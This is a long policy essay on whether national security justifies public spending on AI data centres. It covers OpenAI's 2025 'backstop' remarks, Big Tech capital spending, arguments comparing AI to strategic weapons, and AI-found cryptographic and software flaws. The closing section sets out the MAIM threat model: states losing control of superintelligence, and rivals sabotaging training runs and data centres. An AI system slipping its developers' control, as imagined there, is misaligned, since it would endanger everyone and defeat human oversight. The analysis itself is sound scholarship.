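# Does national security justify public spending on AI data centres that the market would not pay for?

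## What is being claimed, and who has claimed it?

The national-security case for public spending on AI data centres is roughly that advanced artificial intelligence is a strategic asset, comparable to a major weapon system, so a government should help pay for the buildings and chips it depends on even where customers would not. Most of the people who make this case are American, and they see China as the rival. The issue became a public dispute in November 2025, when an executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, appeared to ask for a federal guarantee and withdrew the idea the same day.

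An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model handles its data well. Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or searching a program for security flaws. Both training and inference use compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them. Companies house these chips in data centres, buildings with the power supply and cooling they need. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so the label shifts to newer models every few months. Some developers publish the trained parameters of their models, which are then called open-weight models. Anyone with enough compute, including a foreign army, can download and run one without paying for the training.

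A "backstop", the financial term that caused the trouble, is a promise by a government or company to cover losses or supply money if a private investment falls short. One kind is a loan guarantee, under which the government repays the lender if the borrower does not.

### What private companies already spend

Private companies are building data centres at a pace that Bloomberg's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) described as unparalleled this century. The $650 billion, reported in February, combined the 2026 spending forecasts of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. By October their combined forecast had risen to between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's tally in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

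| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

In the third quarter alone they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of this spending was not on AI. Amazon, for example, spent $79 billion that quarter, of which about $51 billion went to its cloud division.

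Bloomberg produced a larger figure in late October 2026, counting more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. Leases that have not yet started make up $1.3 trillion of it, and other orders $1.9 trillion. The total is only a rough measure of AI spending, because some of the leases run for 30 years, each company reports its commitments differently, and part of the money is for things like content deals. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026), discussing a similar count by the bank Morgan Stanley, notes that such commitments also stay off a company's balance sheet and that the parties could in theory renegotiate them. Developers and suppliers borrow against these commitments before the big companies have paid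 anything, so the lenders financing the buildings would also be affected if the commitments weakened.

The companies can mostly afford the spending for now, but their spare cash is shrinking fast. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, at $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down 70% from a year before. Stanciuc cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of the spending may never pay off. But Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card for the AI boom*, found that demand for AI was plainly strong in the same round of results, and Amazon's management told investors it could pay for its plan and expected to spend more in 2027.

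OpenAI, by contrast, had no large advertising or cloud business to draw on, as Reuters noted in *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers*. In November 2025 it was talking about spending $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, when its revenue was running at a little over $20 billion a year. It is not very surprising that the question of public help came up first at OpenAI.

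### OpenAI and the word "backstop"

The episode began on 27 October, when Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent an eleven-page letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (Lehane, 2025). Later coverage tended to treat the letter either as a request for a bailout or as proof that OpenAI had not asked for one.

Most of the letter is about electricity. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51, a difference Lehane calls the "electron gap". His main proposal is a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year. To reach it, he asks for faster permits, quicker grid connections, federal help with transmission lines and money to train electricians and other tradespeople. He also proposes a reserve of copper, aluminium, rare earths and raw semiconductor materials. He asks for grants, cost-sharing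 agreements, loans or loan guarantees to help manufacturers expand, especially where China distorts the market, and for direct funding to shorten the wait for transformers and other grid parts.

Two requests concern data centres more directly. Congress passed the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit, to bring chip production back to the United States, and Lehane wants it extended to makers of AI servers and grid components and to "AI data centers". He also asks for a "Classified Stargate", named after Stargate, OpenAI's own $500 billion building programme. Private investors and government partners would together set up secure data centres for defence and intelligence agencies, which are short of AI chips, according to the letter.

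The letter asks the government to guarantee loans for manufacturers and the grid, but not OpenAI's own data-centre debt. However, its proposed tax credit for AI data centres would lower the cost of private commercial building, including OpenAI's. Where a partner such as Oracle owns the site, the benefit would presumably reach OpenAI through cheaper compute.

Nine days later, on Wednesday 5 November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke at a *Wall Street Journal* technology conference. *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) includes a transcript. Friar was describing the banks and private investors that might finance chips, and added that governments might play a part. Asked whether that meant a subsidy, Friar replied, "The backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen," and said it would cut the cost of borrowing and let a company borrow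 more against the same equity. The interviewer asked whether that meant a federal backstop for chip investment. "Exactly," Friar replied, then called AI "almost a national strategic asset" and mentioned competition with China. Friar said no when asked whether anything tangible was under way.

The remark had an ordinary commercial reason. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) connects it to the uncertain lifespan of AI data centres. Alphabet, for comparison, told investors in 2026 that its servers and networking equipment generally last six years, and equipment that ages so quickly is hard to use as security for a long loan. Strategic competition came up in the answer only after the financing problem, as a reason for Washington to care about it.

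Late that evening Friar posted a retraction, saying that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. She said she had meant that American strength in technology requires both industry and government to build industrial capacity.

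David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on Thursday 6 November that there would be no federal bailout for AI. According to a Reuters report carried by WMBD Radio, he reasoned that the United States had at least five major companies making frontier models, and "if one fails, others will take its place". He offered easier permitting and power generation instead.

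Later the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States but had not formally applied for any. In a proposal that drew less attention, he wrote that governments might build and own AI infrastructure, provided they kept the gains, and that a "strategic national reserve of computing power" would make sense, according to AFP's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025). The next day unnamed officials told Bloomberg that a backstop was not under consideration, as *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports.

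Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025) compared the denial in Altman's post with the October letter and observed that the company was still lobbying for subsidies, though ones that might help AI builders only indirectly. "Indirectly" seems too mild for a tax credit that would cover data centres. Still, the post and the letter are consistent as far as they go, because Altman ruled out guarantees and bailouts, and the letter had asked for neither for OpenAI's data centres.

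On 18 November, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and Michael Kratsios, head of the science office, to ask what help they planned to give AI companies (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Her five questions covered the forms of help they were considering, the tax credit, the Defense Production Act (a law that lets the government finance industrial capacity for defence), any meetings about a backstop, and any plan to provide one, explicit or implicit. Warren calls tax credits and loan guarantees important tools, but she objects to an arrangement in which investors keep the gains and taxpayers carry the risk, for a company that by her letter's figures had lost $13.5 billion in half a year.

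Warren reads Lehane's October letter correctly on the tax credit but stretches what it says about the Defense Production Act. Lehane mentioned the Act as a source of money for grid equipment, industrial suppliers and a materials reserve, whereas Warren describes a request that could prop up OpenAI's commercial data centres. Warren also raises the possibility that OpenAI is deliberately entangling itself with the economy to force the government to step in. Her evidence is the size and complexity of OpenAI's deals, which would look much the same if the company simply needed the money.

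### The argument in five premises

Nobody in this exchange laid out the whole case. It came in pieces, in a conference answer, some posts and two letters from people who wanted different things. Assembled, the pieces make an argument with five premises:

1. Frontier AI gives a country a security advantage.
2. The advantage depends on data centres.
3. A rival gains if one's own side builds less.
4. The market will build less than security needs.
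5. Public support can fill the gap at acceptable cost.

The US government has more or less adopted the first claim as policy. The White House's *Executive Order 14318* (2025), which President Trump signed in July, includes AI data centres in industrial plans for technologies "essential to national security, economic prosperity, and scientific leadership". A letter that Lehane (2025) sent to the science office in March opens with a similar line from another Trump order. These are statements of policy, not evidence, and they combine two ideas. AI might matter to security because soldiers, spies and code-breakers use it, or because the economy has come to depend on it, which is how Reuters reported the industry's version. The difference matters for subsidy because customers already pay for economic usefulness, and only the benefit that an owner cannot charge anyone for gives the state a reason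 to add its own money.

There is little dispute about the general point that AI depends on data centres, since models need compute for both training and use. It is less clear how much of a country's lead comes from the number of data centres it has. The October letter itself lists chips, data, talent and energy as the resources that keep America ahead, and a shortage of any one of them could make extra buildings pointless.

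The electron gap is OpenAI's main support for the third premise. Lehane writes that China aims to overtake the United States in AI by 2030 and has built momentum in energy production. But the 429 gigawatts are all the generating capacity China added that year, whatever its use. The figure is some evidence of how easily China could power data centres, but much weaker evidence of how many it has or what they do for its army. It also doesn't show whether American restraint would slow a rival down or let it take the lead.

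Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, which is hard to reconcile with the spending figures. Four companies will put over $700 billion into capital goods in one year and expect to spend more the next, so it is hard to see a shortfall. Altman himself argued in his own post that OpenAI and its competitors were already limiting products because they lacked compute, and that OpenAI was more likely to have too little than too much, which would give it a strong commercial reason to build.

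Judging by the October letter, physical constraints often hold builders back. Lead times for critical equipment exceed two years, and one Midwestern transmission line took thirteen years to complete. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Paying companies to order more data centres does not produce more transformers, and might lengthen the wait for them. The case for permits and power lines can therefore be sound even if the case for paying for data centres that customers won't support is weak.

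Some versions of the premise survive this. Customers might want a lot of compute, but less than a government would want in a crisis. Or lenders might pull back, stopping construction for several years whatever the long-run demand. Friar's remark concerns this second possibility. But a financing problem at OpenAI would not necessarily mean a shortage of American compute. Sacks's point about five frontier companies applies here, and Matt Calkins, who runs the software company Appian, told Quartz that most AI spending comes from a few very rich firms that can afford to lose the money. The security argument requires a shortfall across the whole industry, but the evidence so far is mainly of trouble at the industry's most financially stretched company.

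Warren and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, deny that national security would justify anything resembling a bailout. Part of their worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take larger risks when someone else will bear the loss. If lenders expect the federal government to cover their losses, they have less reason to ask whether a data centre will ever find tenants.

### Three conclusions that people draw

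The premises lead to at least three policies, though supporters of public spending often speak as if they led to only one. Each policy requires stronger premises than the one before.

The most modest claim is that the state should buy the compute it needs for its own security work, as it buys ships or satellite launches. Altman's national reserve and the Classified Stargate are both examples, and in 2026 OpenAI compared reserved government compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the American emergency stock of oil. The claim requires only that agencies have useful work for AI and cannot get the right compute when they need it. It doesn't depend on a failure in the wider market, but it justifies buying only what the state needs. In his post about the reserve, as CIOL (2025) quotes it, Altman imagined governments deciding to "offtake a lot of computing power", meaning to contract for it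 in bulk and then choose how to use it. Past some size, a purchase like that is no longer procurement and starts to support the seller's business.

A bolder conclusion is that the state should insure private building against a shortfall. Friar proposed this on the Wednesday afternoon and disowned it by that night. It requires the premise about rivals and a reason to think that private building could stop short in a way that damages security. The shortfall need not have happened yet, which helps explain why the idea can appeal during a boom.

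The US government had already begun to support data centres before Friar spoke. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers*, the July 2025 order directs agencies to encourage data-centre projects with loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* also cites a $1 billion federally backed loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to power Microsoft's data centres. None of this contradicts Sacks, who ruled out rescuing failed companies but not other public support.

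Insurance also raises the question of who gets the profit if things go well, because under a guarantee that gives the public no share, taxpayers bear the losses while the owners keep any profit. Altman said governments should get the profit from infrastructure they own. Warren asked how taxpayers would share in the benefits of any backstop to private firms. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 President Trump was talking about a federal "partnership" with AI companies that might pay dividends to Americans, while Sacks warned against the government taking ownership and control.

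The strongest conclusion is that the state should fund data centres regardless of what customers will pay. None of the main figures in the autumn of 2025 explicitly defended it. The tax credit in the October letter comes closest, but it would cover only part of the cost, so an owner would still need tenants to pay the rest. Taken literally, though, the comparison with weapons implies this conclusion, since no government asks whether a missile submarine has paying customers.

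That conclusion requires all five premises to hold, and the fourth and fifth have to hold at the margin. Even if AI matters to security and data centres matter to AI, the next data centre, beyond those that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others will build anyway, has to add security worth more than the public pays for it.

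## Is advanced AI like a strategic weapon?

Most people who seriously compare AI to a strategic weapon are thinking of systems that do not exist yet. They mean either superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work, or the step before it, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI as capable as people in all areas. So the first premise, that frontier AI gives a country a security advantage, combines a claim about what AI already does for armies and spies with a claim about what it will do once it can run its own research.

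### The case for a decisive weapon

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the most forceful case that advanced AI is like a strategic weapon, chiefly in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. He argues that once AI can do the work of scientists and engineers, a country that has it could run billions of automated researchers day and night and get through decades of military development in a few years.

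Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much such a lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, with equipment 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's technological lead consisted of fairly limited advances: guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights.

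Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves itself quickly. Even nuclear forces might not be safe, because better sensors could find quiet submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He therefore puts superintelligence in a different class from stealth or hypersonic missiles, where a country that falls behind can compensate elsewhere.

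The Gulf War supports the argument less than it appears to, because the coalition had bought its weapons and trained with them for years before using them. Turning a few months' lead in software into working equipment would take factories, materials, testing and officers willing to rely on the result. Aschenbrenner concedes that frictions could slow things down, but falls back on hacking, which needs no factory. Aschenbrenner also has money at stake, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, notes that Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay.

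The essay gives only limited support to the case for subsidising data centres. Aschenbrenner thinks that electricity and construction will limit the largest training clusters more than chips will, and that China could outbuild the United States, a worry much like Lehane's "electron gap". But he also attributes at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, and suggests that America's lead in them could soon be worth as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. Chinese spies could erase that lead because the labs guard their secrets badly, and a spy who copied a finished model's parameters would not need to train anything. On this reasoning, public money should go first to security at the labs.

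Aschenbrenner also expected companies to pay for the construction. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that big technology firms would each invest many hundreds of billions of dollars, which looks about right so far. The best-known case for treating AI as a weapon therefore doesn't depend on companies investing too little.

### The Manhattan Project recommendation

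The comparison reached Congress five months later. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, a reference to the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs.

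The commission proposed giving the executive branch the authority and money to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority grade in defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. These proposals go further towards public funding of data centres on security grounds than anything OpenAI asked for a year later.

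The Manhattan Project is an odd model for this, since its only customer was the government, while the commission wanted to pay companies that already sell to the public. The target is also unclear. The commission defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans in every cognitive domain, then adds that it would surpass the sharpest minds at every task, which is a much higher standard. The commission itself found that the United States led in advanced chips, total compute, cloud services and models, while China had "mixed success". A lead can be worth protecting, but these findings give no reason to think that companies would lose it without public money. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare".

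The commissioners were still promoting the idea in February 2025, when Axios interviewed two of them for *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). The commission's emphasis then shifted. Its 2025 report called for a large quantum technology initiative and mentioned AI alongside it, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

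The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published in November, makes thirty recommendations. The Chinese-language summary in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) mentions no new Manhattan Project among them. On AI, the commission now wants independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, and wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales don't use up manufacturing capacity America needs. It seems less concerned with developing advanced AI first than with who uses which models and who gets the chips.

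The executive branch has acted even less as though AI were a decisive weapon. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue (Gupta and Reddie, 2026, *The LLM Mirage*). It is hard to imagine a government allowing a company to sell plutonium to its main rival on the same terms. Either officials don't believe AI is comparable to such a weapon, or they do and gave in to commercial pressure anyway.

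Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checks the dated forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. The misses include looser export controls. One political forecast is still open. Aschenbrenner expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, according to an outline of the essay on bmannconsulting.com.

### Bombs and models compared

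A nuclear weapon either works or it doesn't, and one that works can destroy a city. AI has no such threshold so far. Each frontier model has been better than the last at many things, but none has decided a war by itself. Aschenbrenner expects the threshold to come when AI takes over AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. Progress since 2024 has been fast enough that this is hard to dismiss, and a government that waited for proof would start too late. But nobody knows how much compute it would take to cross such a threshold, so even a budget office that accepted Aschenbrenner's argument could not tell whether the next data centre matters.

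Advanced AI is also harder to keep from rivals than nuclear weapons are. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are large, slow to build and hard to hide. Even so, China had the bomb by 1964. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy, and a rival can also train a cheaper model on a better model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, some of what American companies spend at the frontier also helps China, and public spending there would too, though how quickly is a separate question. Chips are the part of AI most like plutonium, since few factories can make the best ones and customs officers can stop them at a border.

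Arms treaties have limited warheads by number. An inspector could count AI chips too, but would learn little from the count, because the same chips can answer customers' emails or search for software flaws. AI is also harder to stockpile. Warheads last for decades with maintenance, while Alphabet estimates that its servers last about six years, and newer models overtake a frontier model within months. A state that stockpiled AI would have to keep replacing it, so the cost would be more like that of running an intelligence service than of buying missiles.

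Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows the other could survive an attack and hit back. AI is badly suited to this. Demonstrating a cyberweapon tells the victim what to repair, and a data centre is a large, fixed building with a conspicuous power supply. (Some strategists expect states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage data centres, but that is an argument about racing.)

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would break Cold War-style deterrence by letting one side disarm the other. He explains in a footnote that arms control in the 1980s was stable because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so no crash programme could change the outcome, whereas a country that cheated on an AI treaty might pull decisively ahead in months. The better parallel is the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in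 1948. Superintelligence might be much easier to use than a small stock of atomic bombs, but the blockade is a reason to doubt that a country with the decisive weapon would get its way.

Civilian use is probably the difference between AI and strategic weapons that matters most for the subsidy question. Warheads have no civilian market, so the state has to pay for all of them or go without. Companies develop frontier models mainly to sell them, and the same model can find flaws in military software and draft marketing copy. The government therefore gets much of the military capability as a by-product of a commercial business. That leaves a modest case for public spending on what other customers don't want, such as secure buildings, military versions of models or capacity held back for an emergency.

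### Power through wide use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and the computer, one that many industries can use in many ways. In his view, people who talk about an AI race have the wrong kind of technology in mind. He tells Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the countries that came out ahead in past industrial revolutions spread the leading inventions through their whole economies, without necessarily monopolising them. Education and training that reached large numbers of engineers helped them do this.

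In a South China Morning Post interview, reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding describes the spread of new technology as a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades. *Engines of Power* (2021), which Ding wrote with Allan Dafoe, applies the idea to armed forces, using electricity as the historical case.

Ding has also applied the theory to China. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding calls China a "fast follower" and says the idea that it was poised to overtake America was an illusion. *China's AI Implementation Gap*, also by Ding, points to the country's limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled people. According to CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Ding advises the United States to concentrate on "running fast" instead of restricting China, because it has more training institutions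 of decent quality. The measures proposed are education, more places to train AI engineers, public-private partnerships and help for smaller firms, and do not include subsidised data centres.

If Ding is right, AI still matters a great deal to national power, but the case for subsidising data centres is weaker. Wide adoption needs plenty of compute for inference, but a shipyard that finds a model useful will usually pay to use it. Public money would do more where something else is holding adoption back, such as a lack of trained staff.

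Aschenbrenner partly anticipates this by suggesting that the first superintelligences might be decisive before anyone deployed them widely, for example by shutting down older militaries through hacking. The historical comparison also has a deeper problem, because AI, unlike electricity, can increasingly do engineering work, and the supply of engineers is Ding's main bottleneck. AI could therefore shorten adoption from decades to years. It would help less with procurement rules, legal authority and commanders' trust, which also slow armies down, so Ding's theory probably applies better to armed forces than to software companies.

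*Two Loops*, a USCC paper from March 2026, disagrees with Ding on a different point. It treats widespread use of AI as a source of power but warns that China is good at it. Chinese manufacturers use AI across the country's industrial base, which produces data that outsiders don't have, and open models reduce the compute they need. The paper says that even successful controls on training compute may not stop China from gaining these advantages. This view of the competition is much gloomier than Ding's, but it still gives little reason to subsidise bigger training clusters.

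The frontier still matters. A scholar in a Harvard Kennedy School interview thinks American policy has slowed the leading Chinese labs, even though the interview starts from the view that diffusion decides the contest. Chip controls are a large part of that policy, so compute probably affects who invents things first. But Ding argues that inventing things first has rarely determined which country became the leading power.

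### Small models with large effects

Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, object to the second premise for a more military reason. They think American policy is based on the mistaken belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into building it.

Their best example is Ukraine, whose forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. These run on the Jetson Orin, an Nvidia board roughly 14 times less powerful than the H200 chip. Their other example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to spot radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Neither the Ukrainian models nor the software trained on Zhousidun needs a frontier data centre.

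The argument behind these examples is that if a weapon worth thousands of dollars can reliably destroy one worth millions, the side with the expensive equipment loses by attrition, however good that equipment is. America's forces rely heavily on expensive equipment, such as aircraft carriers and advanced fighters. An enemy needs AI good enough to guide a cheap drone to its target, and matching American spending on data centres would do little to improve that guidance.

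Gupta and Reddie write about export controls and regulation, but their argument also applies to subsidies. Where small models on cheap chips do most of the damage, spending on drones, air defence or good targeting data may improve security more than spending on a data centre.

I would not stretch this too far.

Small models were useful in two cases, but large ones may still add something. A dataset is evidence of what someone wants to build, not of how well the system performs at sea. Gupta and Reddie do not measure how harm varies with compute, and they say that compute is not irrelevant. Their definition of a weaponised system also includes AI that finds software vulnerabilities on its own, an area where frontier models have made some of their clearest contributions.

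### What AI has done for security so far

The largest military test came in the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). We can't tell from this count how many targets the same forces would have hit without AI, or how much the extra strikes mattered.

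One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

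Most of Maven's value seems to have come from adoption. The armed forces had connected the software to their intelligence and weapons, and had people who used it. A frontier model may have helped, but a company had already built it for paying customers. If the press accounts of Minab are right, the failure there was also in adoption. A bigger data centre does not update an old target list, and faster targeting leaves less time to notice that the list is wrong.

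Codebreaking is a stronger reason to compare frontier AI to a strategic weapon. HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, each of which doubles an attacker's work, so halving the number of bits cuts that work by far more than half. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

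Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no secrets were at risk. Still, an intelligence agency that found such a weakness in a system its rivals used would have good reason to keep quiet about it, and even a few months' lead could be valuable. Finding the weakness depended mainly on the quality of the model. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, which is very little compute by the industry's standards.

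AI is also finding ordinary software flaws in large numbers. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled.

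Finding a flaw only helps defenders if someone fixes it. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Elsewhere, repairs lag far behind. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). An attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw. A better model is therefore more immediately useful to an attacker than to a defender, who also needs maintainers with time to make repairs.

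Total compute matters most when a government wants to run many such searches. A thousand efforts the size of the HAWK attack would cost about $100 million, a little over 0.01% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend on capital goods in 2026. Checking every program that an army, a power grid and a banking system depend on could cost far more, and in a crisis the government might want it done in days. That is a reasonable argument for reserving compute, but for defence, the ledger suggests that the searches would soon find flaws much faster than people could fix them.

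## Does spending more in an AI race make a country safer?

Even if the third premise is true and a rival gains when a country builds less, building more may not make the country safer, because the rival can respond. In an arms race, states build up their military power mainly because their rivals are doing the same. Many arms races grow out of the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in a 1978 article. One state takes a precaution, another sees it as a threat and responds, and both can end up less safe even if neither wanted to attack.

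In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking the AI industry to slow down. He also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, presumably so that China would not overtake the United States during the slowdown. China's commerce ministry took this as more evidence that America wants "technological hegemony", as Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, told the state-run *Global Times* that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". A government that subsidised data centres on security grounds would be officially describing them as strategic infrastructure.

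### A simple contest

Economists study races like this with contest models. In a simple version, two states spend x and y on AI, the first state's chance of leading is x/(x + y), and leading is worth 100. The first state's expected net gain is 100x/(x + y) − x.

If the rival spends 25, the first state does best to spend 25 too. When the first state spends x and the rival spends y, one more unit of spending adds 100y/(x + y)² to the first state's expected prize, which is 1 when both spend 25. Another unit adds more than it costs only while the first state is spending less than 25, so it gains by spending up to that level and no further. The same calculation applies to the rival, so neither has a reason to change its spending.

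| Spending | Own chance of leading | Own net gain | Rival's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both spend 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Both spend 12.5 | 50% | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Own side alone cuts to 12.5 | 33% | 20.8 | 41.7 |
| Own side alone rises to 50 | 67% | 16.7 | 8.3 |

So both states can be right to spend 25, even though both would be better off if each spent half as much. The chance of leading depends only on the ratio of their spending, so much of each side's money cancels out the other's. But a state that halves its budget alone loses about 4, while its rival gains almost 17. The third premise holds in this model.

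Spending more is not worthwhile in this example. A state that doubles its budget from 25 to 50 pays an extra 25 for a gain of 16.7. The rival would then do best to cut its own spending to about 20.7, but even after that cut the first state would net only 20.7, less than it had before.

Exaggerating the value of leading is also expensive, because each state spends a quarter of what it thinks leading is worth. If both governments believe it is worth 400 when it is worth only 100, each spends 100 for an even chance at 100 and loses 50 on average.

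The model leaves out accidents, although hurried work on powerful AI could harm both countries. It also assumes that the lead lasts. If it lasts half as long as expected, leading is worth about 50 and each state should spend only 12.5. The model ignores gains, such as new medicines, that reach both countries whoever leads and so aren't worth racing for. It also counts all spending as a cost, whereas American companies build data centres to earn money from them. But even if customers pay for the first 25, any public money on top costs more than it is worth against a rival that also spends 25.

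### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that expects to lose a race can also try to sabotage its rival's equipment. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect this to happen to any country that bids for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

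*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if a rival builds superintelligence and controls it, other states are at its mercy, and if the rival loses control, everyone is in danger. Either way, other states have a reason to stop the project before it finishes. They could start with spying, then use insiders or hackers to covertly sabotage a training run, much as the Stuxnet computer worm disrupted Iran's uranium enrichment. Next, they could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and as a last resort they could fire missiles.

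Spending more does not easily protect a data centre from attack. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They especially criticise the congressional commission's Manhattan Project proposal, because satellites would easily spot a huge government compound in the desert and China would not wait passively for the result.

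If they are right, a subsidy for the largest training clusters could make a country less safe, because public money makes a project look more like a state's bid for dominance. They still want governments to spend on securing a domestic supply of AI chips and building drones, which would help a country compete without threatening rivals with a monopoly.

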